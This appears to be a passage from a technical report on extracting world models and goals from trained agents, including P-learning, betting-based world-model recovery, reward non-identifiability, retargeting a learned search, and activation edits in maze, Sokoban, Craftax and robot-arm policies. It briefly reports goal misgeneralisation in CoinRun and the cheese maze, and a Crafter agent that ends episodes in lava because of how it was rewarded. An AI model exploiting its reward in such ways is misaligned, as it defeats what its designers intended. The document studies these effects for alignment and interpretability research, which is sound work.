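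The figure for snapping stays at 0.8, because a worthless outcome adds nothing to the Q-value whatever its probability. Only the rule that probabilities must sum to 1 corrects it to 0.5. Letcher and colleagues prove that this is what happens in general. The updates converge to

M⁺Q + (I − M⁺M)P₀,

where M⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of M, a substitute for the inverse that exists for any table, and I is the identity matrix. The left-hand term is the part of the world model that the Q-values determine, and the right-hand term is what remains of the initial guess. If M has full rank, meaning here that no column is a weighted sum of the others, then M⁺M = I and the guess drops out completely. Only one world model then fits the Q-values, and if the Q-values are exact, it is the true one.

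A third possible outcome shows why extra goals help. Suppose the door can also jam half open, and the robot can squeeze through a jammed door half the time, so reaching a jammed door is worth 4.5. A Q-value of 4.5 could now mean that the door opens half the time or that it always jams. An observer can tell which if the agent also has Q-values for a second goal, which gives a reward of 10 when the door jams and nothing otherwise. The second Q-value is 0 if the door never jams and 10 if it always does.

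### How many goals are enough

The number of goals needed depends on how unpredictable the environment is. Letcher and colleagues prove that the following numbers are enough if the environment has finitely many states and the Q-values are exact.

| Environment | Sufficient number of goals |
|---|---|
| Deterministic | 1 |
| Each action has at most N possible results, and the observer knows which | N − 1 |
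| Each action has at most N possible results, and the observer doesn't know which | 2N − 1 |
| Any stochastic environment | The number of states |

These numbers hold for "generic" rewards, meaning that they fail with probability zero if the reward for every state is drawn at random from a continuous range. The maze is an exception because its reward is 0 in every cell but one, which leaves many ties. Adding a little random noise to the rewards breaks the ties. Varying the agent's discount factor or policy doesn't always substitute for varying its goals, because with four or more states, some environments are impossible to identify from a single reward, even with the Q-values for every policy and discount factor.

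Letcher and colleagues tested this in FourRooms, a grid of 68 open cells divided into four rooms. In the deterministic version, one goal was enough to recover the world model without error, even though they had added noise to the reward. In a windy version, each move went in the intended direction half the time and veered to each side a quarter of the time. With four goals, a policy planned inside the extracted model came within about 1% of the best possible return on two new goals. The table also gives four goals for this case, because the extraction assumed that a move had only five possible results: reaching one of four neighbouring cells or staying put. In the third version, four special cells teleported the agent to a random cell in the opposite room. With 20 goals, the policy came within about 0.1% of the best return, although the theory guarantees success only with 68.

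Continuous environments have infinitely many states, and the guarantees there usually require goals that cover a whole region. In an experiment with Reacher, a simulated arm with two joints, a few goals were enough to extract an accurate world model. Letcher and colleagues trained an agent to move the arm's fingertip to four positions. The agent's Q-values were poor, with a normalised error of 0.57 (where 0 is perfect), but the extracted world model had an error of only 0.00012. Policies planned inside this model were near-optimal for three new goals, one of which was to reach a particular joint velocity, even though the agent had never received a reward that depended on velocity.

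In MountainCar, a car has to build up speed to climb a hill. Letcher and colleagues trained one agent on four position goals and another on four velocity goals, and extracted almost the same world model from both. This is good evidence that agents with different goals can learn the same facts about their actions. However, the two models were about 42 times closer to each other than to the real environment, so they shared errors. Both agents may have learned these errors, or the extraction may have introduced them.

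In both environments, the network that held the extracted model started from the guess that nothing changes from one step to the next. With so few goals, some of that guess could have remained in the final model, and it would be fairly accurate in a simulation with small steps. But it can't explain all of the models' accuracy, because better agents yielded much more accurate models. Across 42 sizes of Reacher network, the rank correlation between an agent's return and the error of its extracted model was −0.98. Letcher and colleagues haven't tested P-learning on very large environments, and it doesn't cover agents that lack Q-values or see only part of the state.

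P-learning also relies on the observer to enter the right reward. Suppose docking has a Q-value of 5, and the episode ends whether or not it succeeds. If she enters a docking reward of 5, docking will always succeed in the extracted model. If she enters 10, it will succeed half the time, and the model will fit just as well. A mistake about the goal can therefore lead her to wrongly attribute a false belief to the robot. She can detect some mistakes because they imply impossible probabilities (a reward of 4 would require a success rate of 125%), but many go unnoticed. Even the official training reward may be the wrong one to enter. The CoinRun agent, for example, had tied its estimates of future reward to a location instead of the coin.

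### Reading a world model from an agent's choices

Someone who can't read an agent's Q-values may still be able to give it goals and watch what it does. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove that this is enough to recover a world model if the agent is competent at a wide enough range of goals.

The goals are instructions built from steps such as "reach this state eventually" or "reach this state next". An instruction can put steps in sequence and offer alternatives, for example "repair the machine, or find an engineer and tell her that it's broken". The depth n of a goal is the number of steps in its longest sequence. The agent's failure rate δ is measured against the best possible agent, so if the best agent could achieve a goal 50% of the time, an agent with δ = 0.1 must achieve it at least 45% of the time.

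The theorem assumes that the environment has finitely many states and at least two actions, that its transition probabilities don't change, and that some sequence of actions leads from any state to any other. The agent must see the whole state and follow a deterministic policy. If its failure rate is at most δ for all goals up to depth n, where n is greater than 1, an observer can estimate any transition probability P from the agent's policy with an error of at most

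√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For a transition that happens half the time, this gives the following limits.

| Failure rate δ | n = 10 | n = 100 | n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.24 | 0.071 | 0.022 |
| 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.075 | 0.024 |
| 0.9 | 0.75 | 0.22 | 0.071 |

The limit of 0.75 guarantees nothing, since estimating any probability as 0.5 can't be wrong by more than 0.5. But an agent that is only a tenth as successful as the best agent at goals of depth 1,000 must have about as accurate a model as a perfect agent at goals of depth 100. The probabilities of rare events are harder to recover. If a transition happens once in 1,000 tries, then with δ = 0.1 and n = 100 the error could be nearly five times the probability, so an agent can be very capable and still have no good estimate of how often something unusual happens.

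In the proof, an observer offers the agent a series of bets. Suppose a door with a sticky latch opens on 30% of tries and then shuts again. The observer tells the agent to try the door ten times and make one of two predictions come true, either that the door opens at most r times or that it opens more than r times. The agent's first action commits it to one prediction. The chance of at most two openings is 38%, and the chance of at most three is 65%. A perfect agent will therefore bet on "more than r" when r is 2 and on "at most r" when r is 3. From this switch, the observer can infer that the door opens on between about 26% and 35% of tries. With more tries per bet, the range becomes narrower.

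Richens and colleagues also tested agents that broke the theorem's assumptions, in an environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the bound guaranteed nothing. The average error of the recovered model still fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the agents learned to handle deeper goals.

The theorem doesn't apply to myopic agents, which only have to bring about a result at the next step. Such an agent needs to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely it is to work. Richens and colleagues prove that a perfect myopic agent's policy may reveal nothing about the transition probabilities. The theorem also doesn't apply to an agent that pursues a single goal well and ignores other instructions.

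Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the result to agents that choose partly at random and to agents that see only part of the state. For agents that choose partly at random, the failure rate has to be below one half, because an agent that knew nothing about the sticky door could pick its bet by tossing a coin and win half the time, which is at least half as often as the best possible agent. Cifuentes also shows that the agent needs to be competent at far fewer goals than the original proof assumed.

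The theorem recovers the environment's real dynamics, not necessarily the agent's beliefs about them. It assumes the agent is competent, which excludes agents whose beliefs are badly wrong, since they would fail too often. To recover beliefs that may be false, Richens and colleagues assume instead that the agent acts nearly as well as possible according to its own world model. An observer can measure competence by counting successes, but to check this new assumption she would already have to know the agent's world model.

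### Feasibility inside a value function

Many agents train on a single reward, so neither method guarantees that an observer can recover their world models. An observer can still use their values to check whether they have learned particular facts about what is possible. *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function* (Naderi, Akherati and Chen, 2026) tests this in Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional version of Minecraft. The agent earns a reward of 1 the first time it reaches each of 22 achievements, such as collecting wood or mining a diamond, and gains or loses 0.1 when its health rises or falls. Its value function estimates future reward from its current observation.

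Naderi and colleagues edited one part of the observation at a time and recorded how the value function's estimate changed. A diamond is useful only to an agent with an iron pickaxe. If the value function had learned only that diamonds go with reward, it would rate a scene with a diamond highly whether or not the agent had the pickaxe. The researchers took 3,483 moments just before the agent mined its first diamond and made four versions of each, with the diamond, the pickaxe, both or neither. The version with both had the highest value in 95.61% of cases, compared with 25% for a random ranking.

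| Test | Share of cases with the expected ranking |
|---|---|
| A diamond adds value only with an iron pickaxe | 95.61% |
| Iron adds value only with a stone pickaxe | 87.67% |
| A ripe plant has a higher value than an unripe one | 99.31% |
| Water matters most when the agent is thirsty and in poor health | 82.25% |
| Food matters most when the agent is hungry and in poor health | 83.24% |

The value function clearly distinguishes a diamond the agent can mine from one it can't. This is weaker evidence of a world model than P-learning provides, because a network could learn that a diamond plus a pickaxe means high value without predicting what happens when the pickaxe strikes. The edits were also imperfect, because Naderi and colleagues replaced the diamonds with stone, which the agent can also mine. They chose moments from successful attempts, so the test covers only diamonds within immediate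 reach.

Another result shows how the two kinds of information mix. The agent has no memory, but its inventory indicates how many achievements it has collected, and each gives a reward only once. When Naderi and colleagues swapped inventories between early and late moments in an episode, the late inventory lowered the estimated value of both scenes in 89.1% of episodes. A scene with stone usually had a *lower* value when the agent held a wooden pickaxe, even though the pickaxe lets it mine stone. The pickaxe gives the agent more options but also indicates that some of the reward is gone, and the value function combines both effects in one number.

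The agent ended 69% of its episodes by walking into lava because of how it was rewarded, although someone watching might conclude that it couldn't recognise lava. In 72% of these cases, the estimated value just before the last step was negative. Losing health reduces the reward by 0.1, and regaining it later adds slightly less than 0.1 because of discounting, so an agent with few achievements left to collect may do best to end the episode. Walking into lava ended it without a penalty. When Naderi and colleagues trained another agent with a penalty of 2 for dying, the behaviour stopped.

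### Why behaviour doesn't determine a goal

Inverse reinforcement learning usually assumes that the agent acts optimally or nearly so. Even then, the agent's behaviour leaves some ambiguity about its reward. For example, doubling every reward or adding the same amount to all of them doesn't change the best policy. This ambiguity is harmless because the agent's preferences stay the same. Other ambiguities disappear if the observer watches the agent act optimally in enough different environments.

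*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes an ambiguity that arises when an observer doesn't know how rational an agent is, and that more observation can't remove. The paper is about people, whose errors are systematic, but its mathematics applies to any agent. In the paper, a planner is a function that takes a reward function and returns a policy. It includes all of the agent's skill, biases and false beliefs. A planner p and a reward R are compatible with a policy π if p(R) = π.

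To make the problem as easy as possible, they assume that the observer knows the policy and the environment perfectly. Even so, every reward function is compatible with every policy, because there is always a planner that returns that policy whatever the reward. Suppose our robot fetches the key, opens the door and docks. All of these explanations fit:

| Planner | Reward |
|---|---|
| Gets as much reward as possible | 10 for docking |
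| Gets as little reward as possible | −10 for docking |
| Takes whichever action pays most immediately | 1 for each action that the robot in fact takes |
| Follows this policy whatever the reward | 0 for everything |

The robot with a reward of −10 for docking is perfectly anti-rational, meaning it always acts to minimise its reward. For any planner p, Armstrong and Mindermann define −p as the planner that responds to each reward R as p would respond to −R. Then −p(−R) = p(R), since the two minus signs cancel. The rational robot rewarded for docking and the anti-rational robot penalised for it therefore behave identically in every possible corridor.

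Scientists routinely choose the simplest theory that fits the data. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this doesn't help the observer reject the anti-rational explanation, even though it seems absurdly complicated. They measure an explanation's complexity as the length of the shortest computer program that produces it.

1. Any compatible pair produces the policy when one applies the planner to the reward. A program for the pair therefore can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy.
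2. The last two explanations in the table come almost directly from the policy, so their programs are only slightly longer than that. They are among the simplest explanations available.
3. A sensible explanation of a person has to describe her biases separately from her preferences, which takes more information. Simplicity therefore counts against it.
4. The anti-rational version of the sensible explanation needs only two extra minus signs, so it is about equally simple.

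The length of a program depends on the programming language, and one could invent a language in which the sensible explanation is very short. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore claim their result only for "reasonable" languages, which nobody has managed to define precisely. But choosing a language because it favours the sensible explanation would itself be an assumption about the agent.

Acting on the inferred reward can be dangerous. A machine that served a person according to the negated reward would give her what she least wants. Without some assumption about the planner, anything the machine does is at least half as bad as the worst possible mistake under some reward function.

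People nevertheless infer one another's goals all the time, and often agree about who is being irrational. Armstrong and Mindermann take this as a sign that people share "normative assumptions", which can't come from observation alone. With a trained agent, an engineer also has evidence besides behaviour. If she knows that training repeatedly adjusted a robot's policy towards higher reward, she has little reason to think that the robot docks despite hating it. But several goals may fit the training situations, and she can't tell from this knowledge which one the robot learned, as CoinRun showed.

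### What added assumptions buy

A common assumption is that the agent is noisily rational, meaning that it usually picks the better action but sometimes errs. The probability of an action is then proportional to e^(βQ), where Q is the action's value and β measures how rational the agent is. Suppose a robot docks 88% of the time and waits the other 12%. The logarithm of 0.88 / 0.12 is about 2, so β times the difference in value between docking and waiting is about 2. If β is 1, docking is worth about 2 more than waiting, and if β is 2, it is worth about 1 more. If β is −1, docking is worth about 2 less, and the robot usually picks the worse action. Assuming that β is positive rules out this last case, and assuming a particular β also fixes the scale of the values.

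A model that assumes people make only random errors fails when their errors are systematic. If a robot keeps trying to turn a handle on a sliding door, an observer using this model will conclude that it likes turning handles. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) works out, for each of the standard models of behaviour, exactly how much ambiguity about the reward remains and how far an agent can depart from the model before the observer draws false conclusions. Each model leaves some ambiguity, and the relationship between what people want and what they do is too complex for any simple model to capture fully.

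Researchers can also design the observations so that a weaker assumption is enough. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) does this for robots that learn from human demonstrations. Suppose a person shows a robot how to carry a cup and moves it over a laptop. She may not mind the risk, or she may not have thought of it. The robot can ask for more demonstrations in which she pays attention to the laptop. The method gives each feature of the task its own rationality parameter, which is high for the features she was told to watch. If she now avoids the laptop, the robot can attribute her earlier behaviour to inattention rather than indifference. The method assumes that both sets of demonstrations reflect the same reward, so it works only if the instruction changed what she noticed but not what she wanted.

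Each method infers one unknown by taking the others as given. Richens and colleagues infer a world model from a policy and its goals, and inverse reinforcement learning infers a goal from a policy and a world model. An observer who has only the policy can always explain it by either a strange belief or a strange goal. If a robot never tries a door, for example, it may believe the door is locked or want nothing behind it. The observer can give the robot a key or a reason to enter, but she can't interpret the result without an assumption about how it responds to keys and reasons.

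### Recoverable information and separate parts

None of these results shows that an agent stores its beliefs in a separate component. Richens and colleagues state that their theorem proves only that the policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses one to plan. For example, a robot could have an enormous table that lists the best first move for every goal. If the table is accurate, an observer can run the betting procedure on it and recover the transition probabilities, although no entry in the table is a transition probability. The information is spread over thousands of entries, and the observer does most of the computation needed to extract it.

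Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, use a similar case to argue that good performance isn't enough to show that a network has a world model. A program could predict the next board in noughts and crosses perfectly by looking up the sequence of moves in a table, but calling that a model of the game would be unhelpful. They require that a simple function, such as a linear probe, can compute the state of the world from the network's activations. The function has to be simple because a complicated one could do the modelling itself. They also ask whether the same simple function could have computed the state directly from the input, in which case the network didn't learn it. Their definition covers only the current state of the world, not how actions would change it.

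Whether an agent stores a world model matters to an engineer who wants to change its beliefs. P-learning could extract the same world model from a robot that plans with a stored transition function and from one that stores only Q-values for many goals. Editing the first robot's transition function changes its behaviour for every goal at once. Editing the model extracted from the second robot changes only the engineer's copy, so she would also have to recalculate the robot's Q-values for every goal and write them back.

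An agent can also store information that an observer can't recover from its behaviour. A myopic robot could contain a detailed and accurate map of the building, but its policy might reveal none of the map's transition probabilities because its goals never require them. A probe might find the map even though the betting procedure would not. Separability in information and separability by intervention are therefore different properties, and neither guarantees the other.

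## Finding and changing goals inside trained policies

To give a robot a new goal without retraining it, an engineer has to find something inside its network that she can change without harming its skills. Researchers have tried this on game-playing agents and on robot arms.

### Retargeting the search

Wentworth (2022), in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, proposes "Just Retarget the Search", a simple way to make an AI system pursue what its developers intend. The proposal assumes that training has produced a general-purpose search process inside the network, which takes a goal as input and looks for a plan that reaches it. It also assumes that the network's internal concepts roughly match human ones (the natural abstraction hypothesis). If both assumptions hold, an engineer can find the search process and the network's concept of the desired target, such as "what the user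 intends", and set that concept as the search's goal.

In our robot, the engineer would replace "charging point" with "workshop" in the input to the search. The robot would then use what it has already learned about keys and doors to get there.

Wentworth thinks the engineer may have to build the target from several of the network's concepts if no single one matches it. She may also have to repeat the edit throughout training, starting before the search process has fully formed. Someone still has to choose the right target, and Wentworth wouldn't want to try the method on a superintelligent system because a slightly wrong target could be disastrous.

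A commenter on the post objects that most of the work in a practical search is deciding which plans to consider. Suppose a system generates ten plans and picks the best one. If an engineer changes only what counts as "best", the system will still pick from plans it generated for its old goal.

The commenter applies the same point to A*, a standard planning algorithm. A* scores each partial plan by adding its cost so far to a heuristic, which is an estimate of the remaining cost, and it explores the plans with the lowest scores first. Suppose our robot is in a long corridor, with the charging point ten steps to the east and the workshop ten steps to the west, and its heuristic is the distance to the charging point. An engineer makes the workshop the goal but doesn't change the heuristic. One step east scores 1 + 9 = 10, and one step west scores 1 + 11 = 12. The search will examine all ten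 squares to the east before it examines any to the west.

Wentworth replies that a search process can generate its own heuristics by relaxation, which means solving an easier version of the problem. For example, if the walls of a maze are ignored, the shortest route between two points is a straight line, and its length is a usable heuristic for any start and destination. This heuristic depends on the environment but not on the goal. In the corridor, a search that measured the distance to whatever goal it was given would head west immediately. Wentworth also expects the search process to call itself on subproblems, such as fetching a key. The engineer should change only the outermost call's goal, so that the search can still set its own subgoals.

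The commenter accepts that a network could work this way but expects trained systems to depend much more on tricks specific to their training, with search playing a small part. Another commenter points to the chess program Stockfish, which searches quickly because it has specialised heuristics for judging which side will win. Those heuristics and its tables of solved endgames would be useless if someone asked it to maximise the number of pawns it ever has. One reply is that systems as specialised as Stockfish do not pose the greatest danger.

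Wentworth thinks retargeting would work even on a person. He lists tasks a colleague has had at work, including finding housing for 13 people at two days' notice and shipping books abroad by Christmas, and infers that people have a search process that accepts new goals all the time. But he also says most people seldom use it and mostly act out of habit.

The two sides disagree about how much an agent's options depend on its old goal. Changing the goal is enough if the network generates new candidate plans for each goal, but if training has built the old goal into the candidates, the engineer has to change those too.

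### Moving the cheese

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) reports an early test on a network that Langosco and colleagues had trained to find cheese in mazes. In training, the cheese was always in the 5 × 5 area at the top right. In new mazes with the cheese elsewhere, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the top-right corner, which is another case of goal misgeneralisation.

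Mini and colleagues could partly predict whether the network would go to the cheese or the corner. In about 5,000 mazes, they looked at the square where the two routes diverge. A simple statistical model using three distances predicted the network's choice there 82.4% of the time, compared with 71.4% for always guessing "cheese". The network was more likely to go for cheese that was closer in a straight line, even after they allowed for the number of steps needed to reach it.

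The researchers then looked at a layer about halfway through the network. Its activations form 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 grid that roughly maps the maze. Eleven of these channels had high activations where the cheese was. To test whether these channels affected behaviour, they replaced the channels' activations with those from a different maze. The network's most likely move at the dividing square changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was somewhere else in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore influence the network mainly, but not only, through the position of the cheese.

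Next, they set one of the layer's 32,768 activations, in a single channel, to a high value. The network often went to the maze location corresponding to that activation and ignored the real cheese. To measure how reliably this worked, they removed the cheese, targeted each square of the maze in turn, and calculated the geometric mean of the probabilities of the moves along the direct path to it. On 13 × 13 mazes, the average was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. Because the probabilities multiply, the chance of following a ten-step path exactly is about 1.3% at 0.647 per step and about twice that, 2.6%, at 0.695.

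Putting real cheese on a square worked better than either edit. Mini and colleagues infer that the network also tracks the cheese in ways they hadn't found. The edits worked less well for squares far from the path to the top-right corner, which suggests that the network's tendency to head for that corner still affected where it went.

The 11 channels that Mini and colleagues describe as goal representations record where the cheese is. Editing them redirects the network, much as moving the charging point on a robot's map would redirect the robot. The network can still find its way between the walls after the edit, so its representation of the available moves is intact. Nobody had located what makes the network go towards cheese, which an engineer would need to change to make it avoid cheese.

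*Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025) describes an edit that changes how attractive a place is to an agent. The agent receives its goal as an input and learns a list of numbers for every state. It tends to head for states whose numbers resemble the goal's, even when there is a shorter path to the goal. In a world of four rooms, the researchers replaced the numbers for every state in one room with the negative of the goal's numbers. The agent then reached the goal by paths that avoided that room. An observer might have thought the room was locked, although it was as easy to enter as before. The researchers call these experiments preliminary.

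### Plans in a Sokoban agent

Unlike these two studies, *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) looked for a search process. It studied an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. Each level has four boxes and four targets on an 8 × 8 grid, and a careless push can make the level unsolvable. The agent's designers gave it no explicit world model and no planning procedure. Its network has three layers with memory and runs through them three times before each move.

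Bush and colleagues guessed that a plan would consist of information about individual squares. They trained one set of probes to predict the direction from which the agent would next step onto a square, and another to predict the direction in which it would next push a box off that square. Both sets could also predict "never". Each probe received only a layer's 32 activations for that square. Similar probes trained on the board itself did much worse, so the original probes were decoding information that the agent had computed, rather than computing it from the positions of the boxes.

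Drawn as arrows on the board, the predictions usually form connected routes from boxes to targets. Several routes grow at once over successive rounds of computation, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Bush and colleagues compare this to a parallel bidirectional search, though the comparison comes from looking at examples and is less certain than the results of the probes. In some levels, a longer route replaces a short one that turns out to be infeasible. When the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps, which gave it 15 extra rounds of computation, the arrows predicted its later moves more accurately.

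They then tried to change the plans. They designed levels with a short route and a long one, where the agent normally took the short one. In 200 levels the two routes were for the agent itself, and in another 200 they were for a box. They added the probe's list of numbers for "never" to the activations for squares on the short route. At the start of the long route, they added the list for the direction that leads along it. An edit counted as successful only if the agent solved the level by the long route. As a control, they repeated the edits with numbers from untrained, random probes, scaled to a similar size.

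| Layer edited | Agent's route: trained probes | Agent's route: random probes | Box's route: trained probes | Box's route: random probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random edits succeeded surprisingly often, so some disturbances are evidently enough to push the agent off the short route. Their success rates varied widely between random probes, with standard deviations of up to 38 percentage points. But the trained probes did better in every comparison, most clearly in the third layer.

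These edits changed how the agent pursued its goal but not the goal itself, since it still pushed every box onto a target. They support the view that a network can learn something like a search without being programmed to do so. They don't show that an engineer could redirect the search to a new goal, and *Searching for Goals*, which the next part describes, calls retargeting infeasible in this environment. A search that works backwards from the targets also builds the goal into the candidate plans, which is consistent with the commenter's objection to Wentworth. Such a search would still be easy to retarget if it started from whatever squares the network marked as targets.

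The label "never" mixes options with goals because Bush and colleagues trained their probes on what the agent went on to do. It covers both walls, which the agent can't step onto, and empty squares that it has no reason to step onto. Adding "never" to the short route might make the agent treat the route as blocked or pointless, or might only cancel its intention to use it. Telling these apart would require separate probes for squares the agent could reach and squares it would benefit from reaching.

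### Goals as reflexes in Craftax

A game in which the agent has to switch between many subgoals is a better place to look for a retargetable search. *Searching for Goals*, a blog post about a project inspired by Wentworth's proposal, uses Craftax, a two-dimensional game based on Minecraft. The agent earns rewards for a long series of achievements that require gathering resources, making tools and fighting monsters. The agent is a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, with about 5 million weights.

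Researchers trained probes on the agent's activations to predict which of several likely goals it was pursuing. The probes were accurate, but so were probes given only the agent's observation and inventory. In Craftax, the observation and inventory usually make it obvious what to do next. For example, an agent standing beside a tree with nothing in its inventory will probably collect wood. The probes' accuracy was therefore not evidence that the agent stored a goal. Adding the probes' weights to the agent's activations also did not make it pursue other goals.

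A second method worked better. The researchers trained copies of the agent on new rewards, such as rewarding only cow kills, while penalising large changes to the weights. They then transplanted only the weights that had changed most into the original agent. Transplanting between 500 and 50,000 weights, or 0.01% to 1% of the total, was enough for the original agent to match the retrained copy on the new task.

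The post concludes that the agent has goal-related reflexes that an engineer can partly redirect, but no long-range reasoning that she could aim at a goal of her choice. The transplants seemed to strengthen immediate associations, such as attacking a cow when one is nearby. Wentworth's proposal also needs one input that accepts any goal, whereas here each goal had its own set of weights, so the engineer has to train a copy on each new goal before transplanting anything. She may only be strengthening habits that the agent acquired because killing cows was useful in the original game.

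The researchers call the evidence from the transplants inconclusive. They also looked only for goals that they had thought of and that a simple probe could detect. The result may not extend to agents built on language models, because an agent trained on a lot of human text might already have concepts for most goals an engineer would want to give it.

### Steering how a robot arm moves

The vision-language-action models that control some robots begin as models trained on images and text. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025) tested whether these models keep usable concepts from that earlier training. Part of each layer adds up thousands of fixed lists of numbers, giving each list a weight that depends on the input. Researchers can translate a list into the words it makes more likely. Häon and colleagues chose lists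 whose words related to "fast", "slow", "up" or "low", and set their weights to a constant while the model ran.

OpenVLA, a model with 7 billion weights, was steered on ten long tasks in simulation. The "fast" edits made the arm move 28% further on average than the "slow" edits did, and up to 149% further in some settings. "Up" edits had little effect in the early layers and a much larger one in the late layers.

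They also steered Pi0-FAST, a version of Pi0, on a real arm. First they trained it on demonstrations that varied in height or speed, without mentioning these differences in the instructions. When the task was to put a toy penguin in a basket, the "low" edit produced the lowest movements over ten attempts. In another task, the "slow" edit produced the slowest predicted movements. The arm carried out only the unedited movements in the speed test, while the researchers recorded what the edited model would have done. The "high" and "fast" edits made little difference compared with no edit, and neither did boosting randomly chosen lists. Adding words such as "low" to the instruction had a weaker effect than the edits.

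These edits change how the arm moves. An engineer might use them to slow a robot near people, but they don't show whether she could change which object it picks up. Häon and colleagues also found that the same list could have different effects in different models and tasks, so she would have to recheck each edit after retraining.

### Where the instruction, the scene and the movement meet

In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) studied what sets a robot's goal. They compared five vision-language-action models and a robot policy that takes no instructions. Three of the five, Pi0.5, SmolVLA and GR00T N1.5, have a vision-language part that reads the images and the instruction and a separate "action expert" that generates movements. In the other two, OpenVLA-OFT and X-VLA, the division is less clear.

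In their main experiment, they record the action expert's activations while the robot completes task A, then write them into the expert at every step while the robot looks at the scene for task B. If the activations encode "pick up the cup", the robot should look for a cup in the new scene. If they encode a movement to a particular place, it should go to where the cup was in the old scene.

Pi0.5 followed the movements of task A in 99.6% of 1,968 episodes and completed task B in only 2.6%. The rates for following task A were 96.4% for OpenVLA-OFT and 99.8% for X-VLA, where the copying had to use each model's single pathway. These three rates exclude steps where the movement was about equally similar to both tasks, and including those steps lowers one model's rate to 52.8%. SmolVLA and GR00T N1.5 followed task A only 52.1% and 57.0% of the time, and GR00T's rate fell to 6.7% when Grant and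 colleagues compared gripper velocity instead.

The copied activations were unlike anything the expert normally produces in the new scene, so the robot might have been falling back on some familiar movement. As a control, Grant and colleagues injected random numbers of the same overall size into Pi0.5. Over 200 episodes, its movements were closer to task A 45.5% of the time, which is about chance level. The random numbers spoiled its performance but didn't make it carry out the other task.

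They repeated the experiment on a real arm running Pi0.5. When they injected activations from a block-stacking task, the arm went for the blocks in all 26 attempts, although the instruction was to put a soft toy in a bowl. When they injected activations from the toy task under the block-stacking instruction, it went for the toy in 18 of 26 attempts. The arm never went for the wrong object without injection, and did so once in 48 attempts when they injected random numbers. They then moved the target object 10 to 15 cm. In all 50 attempts with injected activations, the arm went to the old position, where it closed its gripper on nothing or picked up the wrong block. Without injection, it went to the object's new position.

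So the model as a whole can find an object that has moved, but by this stage the expert's activations represent a location rather than an object. As this report uses the terms, they hold neither a goal nor an affordance. An engineer who overwrites them can control where the arm goes, but the arm can no longer adjust to what is there. Grant and colleagues note that their simulations can't rule out that the coordinates are relative to parts of the scene instead of absolute.

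#### When the scene supplies the goal

Grant and colleagues left the instruction blank to see how much it matters. In the "object" tasks, the objects on the table usually indicate what to do. In the "goal" tasks, the same scene allows several tasks, and only the instruction distinguishes them.

| Model | Object tasks: instruction / blank | Goal tasks: instruction / blank |
|---|---|---|
| Pi0.5 | 91.0% / 31.6% | 92.6% / 5.8% |
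| OpenVLA-OFT | 100% / 96.0% | 98.0% / 12.0% |
| X-VLA | 100% / 60.0% | 94.0% / 10.0% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 93.0% / 70.0% | 97.0% / 0% |

SmolVLA completed none of 500 object tasks without an instruction, but the other models could often complete tasks from the scene alone. When told *not* to do a task, Pi0.5 did it anyway in 96.7% of 30 attempts. Yet a probe could identify the kind of instruction from every model's activations with over 99% accuracy, so the networks contained this information even though it often didn't change what the robot did.

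During training, each object scene went with one task, so what the scene permitted and what the robot should do there were nearly the same thing, much like the coin and the end of the level in CoinRun. Training of this kind does little to make a model represent the two separately, and the only way to find out whether it does is to test it in scenes that allow several tasks.

In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, Wulff and Cangelosi (2026) looked more closely at how particular words affect the action expert. They altered instructions in five ways and measured how much each layer's response to the change affected the predicted movements. They tested Pi0.5 and GR00T N1.7 on 10,000 moments from recorded demonstrations.

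Reversing a direction, such as changing "left" to "right", had some of the largest effects, and a blank instruction also had a strong effect. Naming an object that wasn't in the scene had little effect. In GR00T, it made about as much difference as using a synonym for the object that was there. A robot that checked its instructions against its affordances should behave quite differently when told to pick up a missing object, because the scene doesn't permit that goal, but these models mostly carried on.

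In GR00T, the instruction had most of its effect in the early layers of the action expert, while in Pi0.5 the effect was spread over the earliest layers and some later ones. Wulff and Cangelosi relied partly on a fast approximation to the full test. Its correlation with the full test was 0.95 for GR00T but only 0.09 for Pi0.5, so the results by layer are less reliable for Pi0.5. They also compared every prediction with the original demonstration, so if the instruction changed from "left" to "right" and the robot correctly went right, this counted as an error. The experiment therefore measures how much the words influence the movement, not whether the model understands them.

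#### Restoring a goal without an instruction

Grant and colleagues also tried to set the goal directly by editing activations in the vision-language part. They calculated how the activations differ between the real instruction and meaningless filler of the same length, then added that difference while the model read only the filler. The table shows how often the robot completed the chosen task. The controls added random numbers of the same size, or the difference calculated for another task.

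| Model | Filler only | Real instruction | Filler + edit | Filler + random edit | Filler + other task's edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pi0.5 | 12/150 | 139/150 | 113/150 | 6/150 | 2/150 |
| SmolVLA | 0/50 | 46/50 | 26/50 | 0/150 | 1/150 |
| X-VLA | 2/90 | 86/90 | 50/90 | 3/90 | 0/90 |
| GR00T N1.5 | 3/100 | 91/100 | 93/100 | 10/100 | 0/100 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 6/30 | 30/30 | 8/30 | 6/30 | 0/30 |

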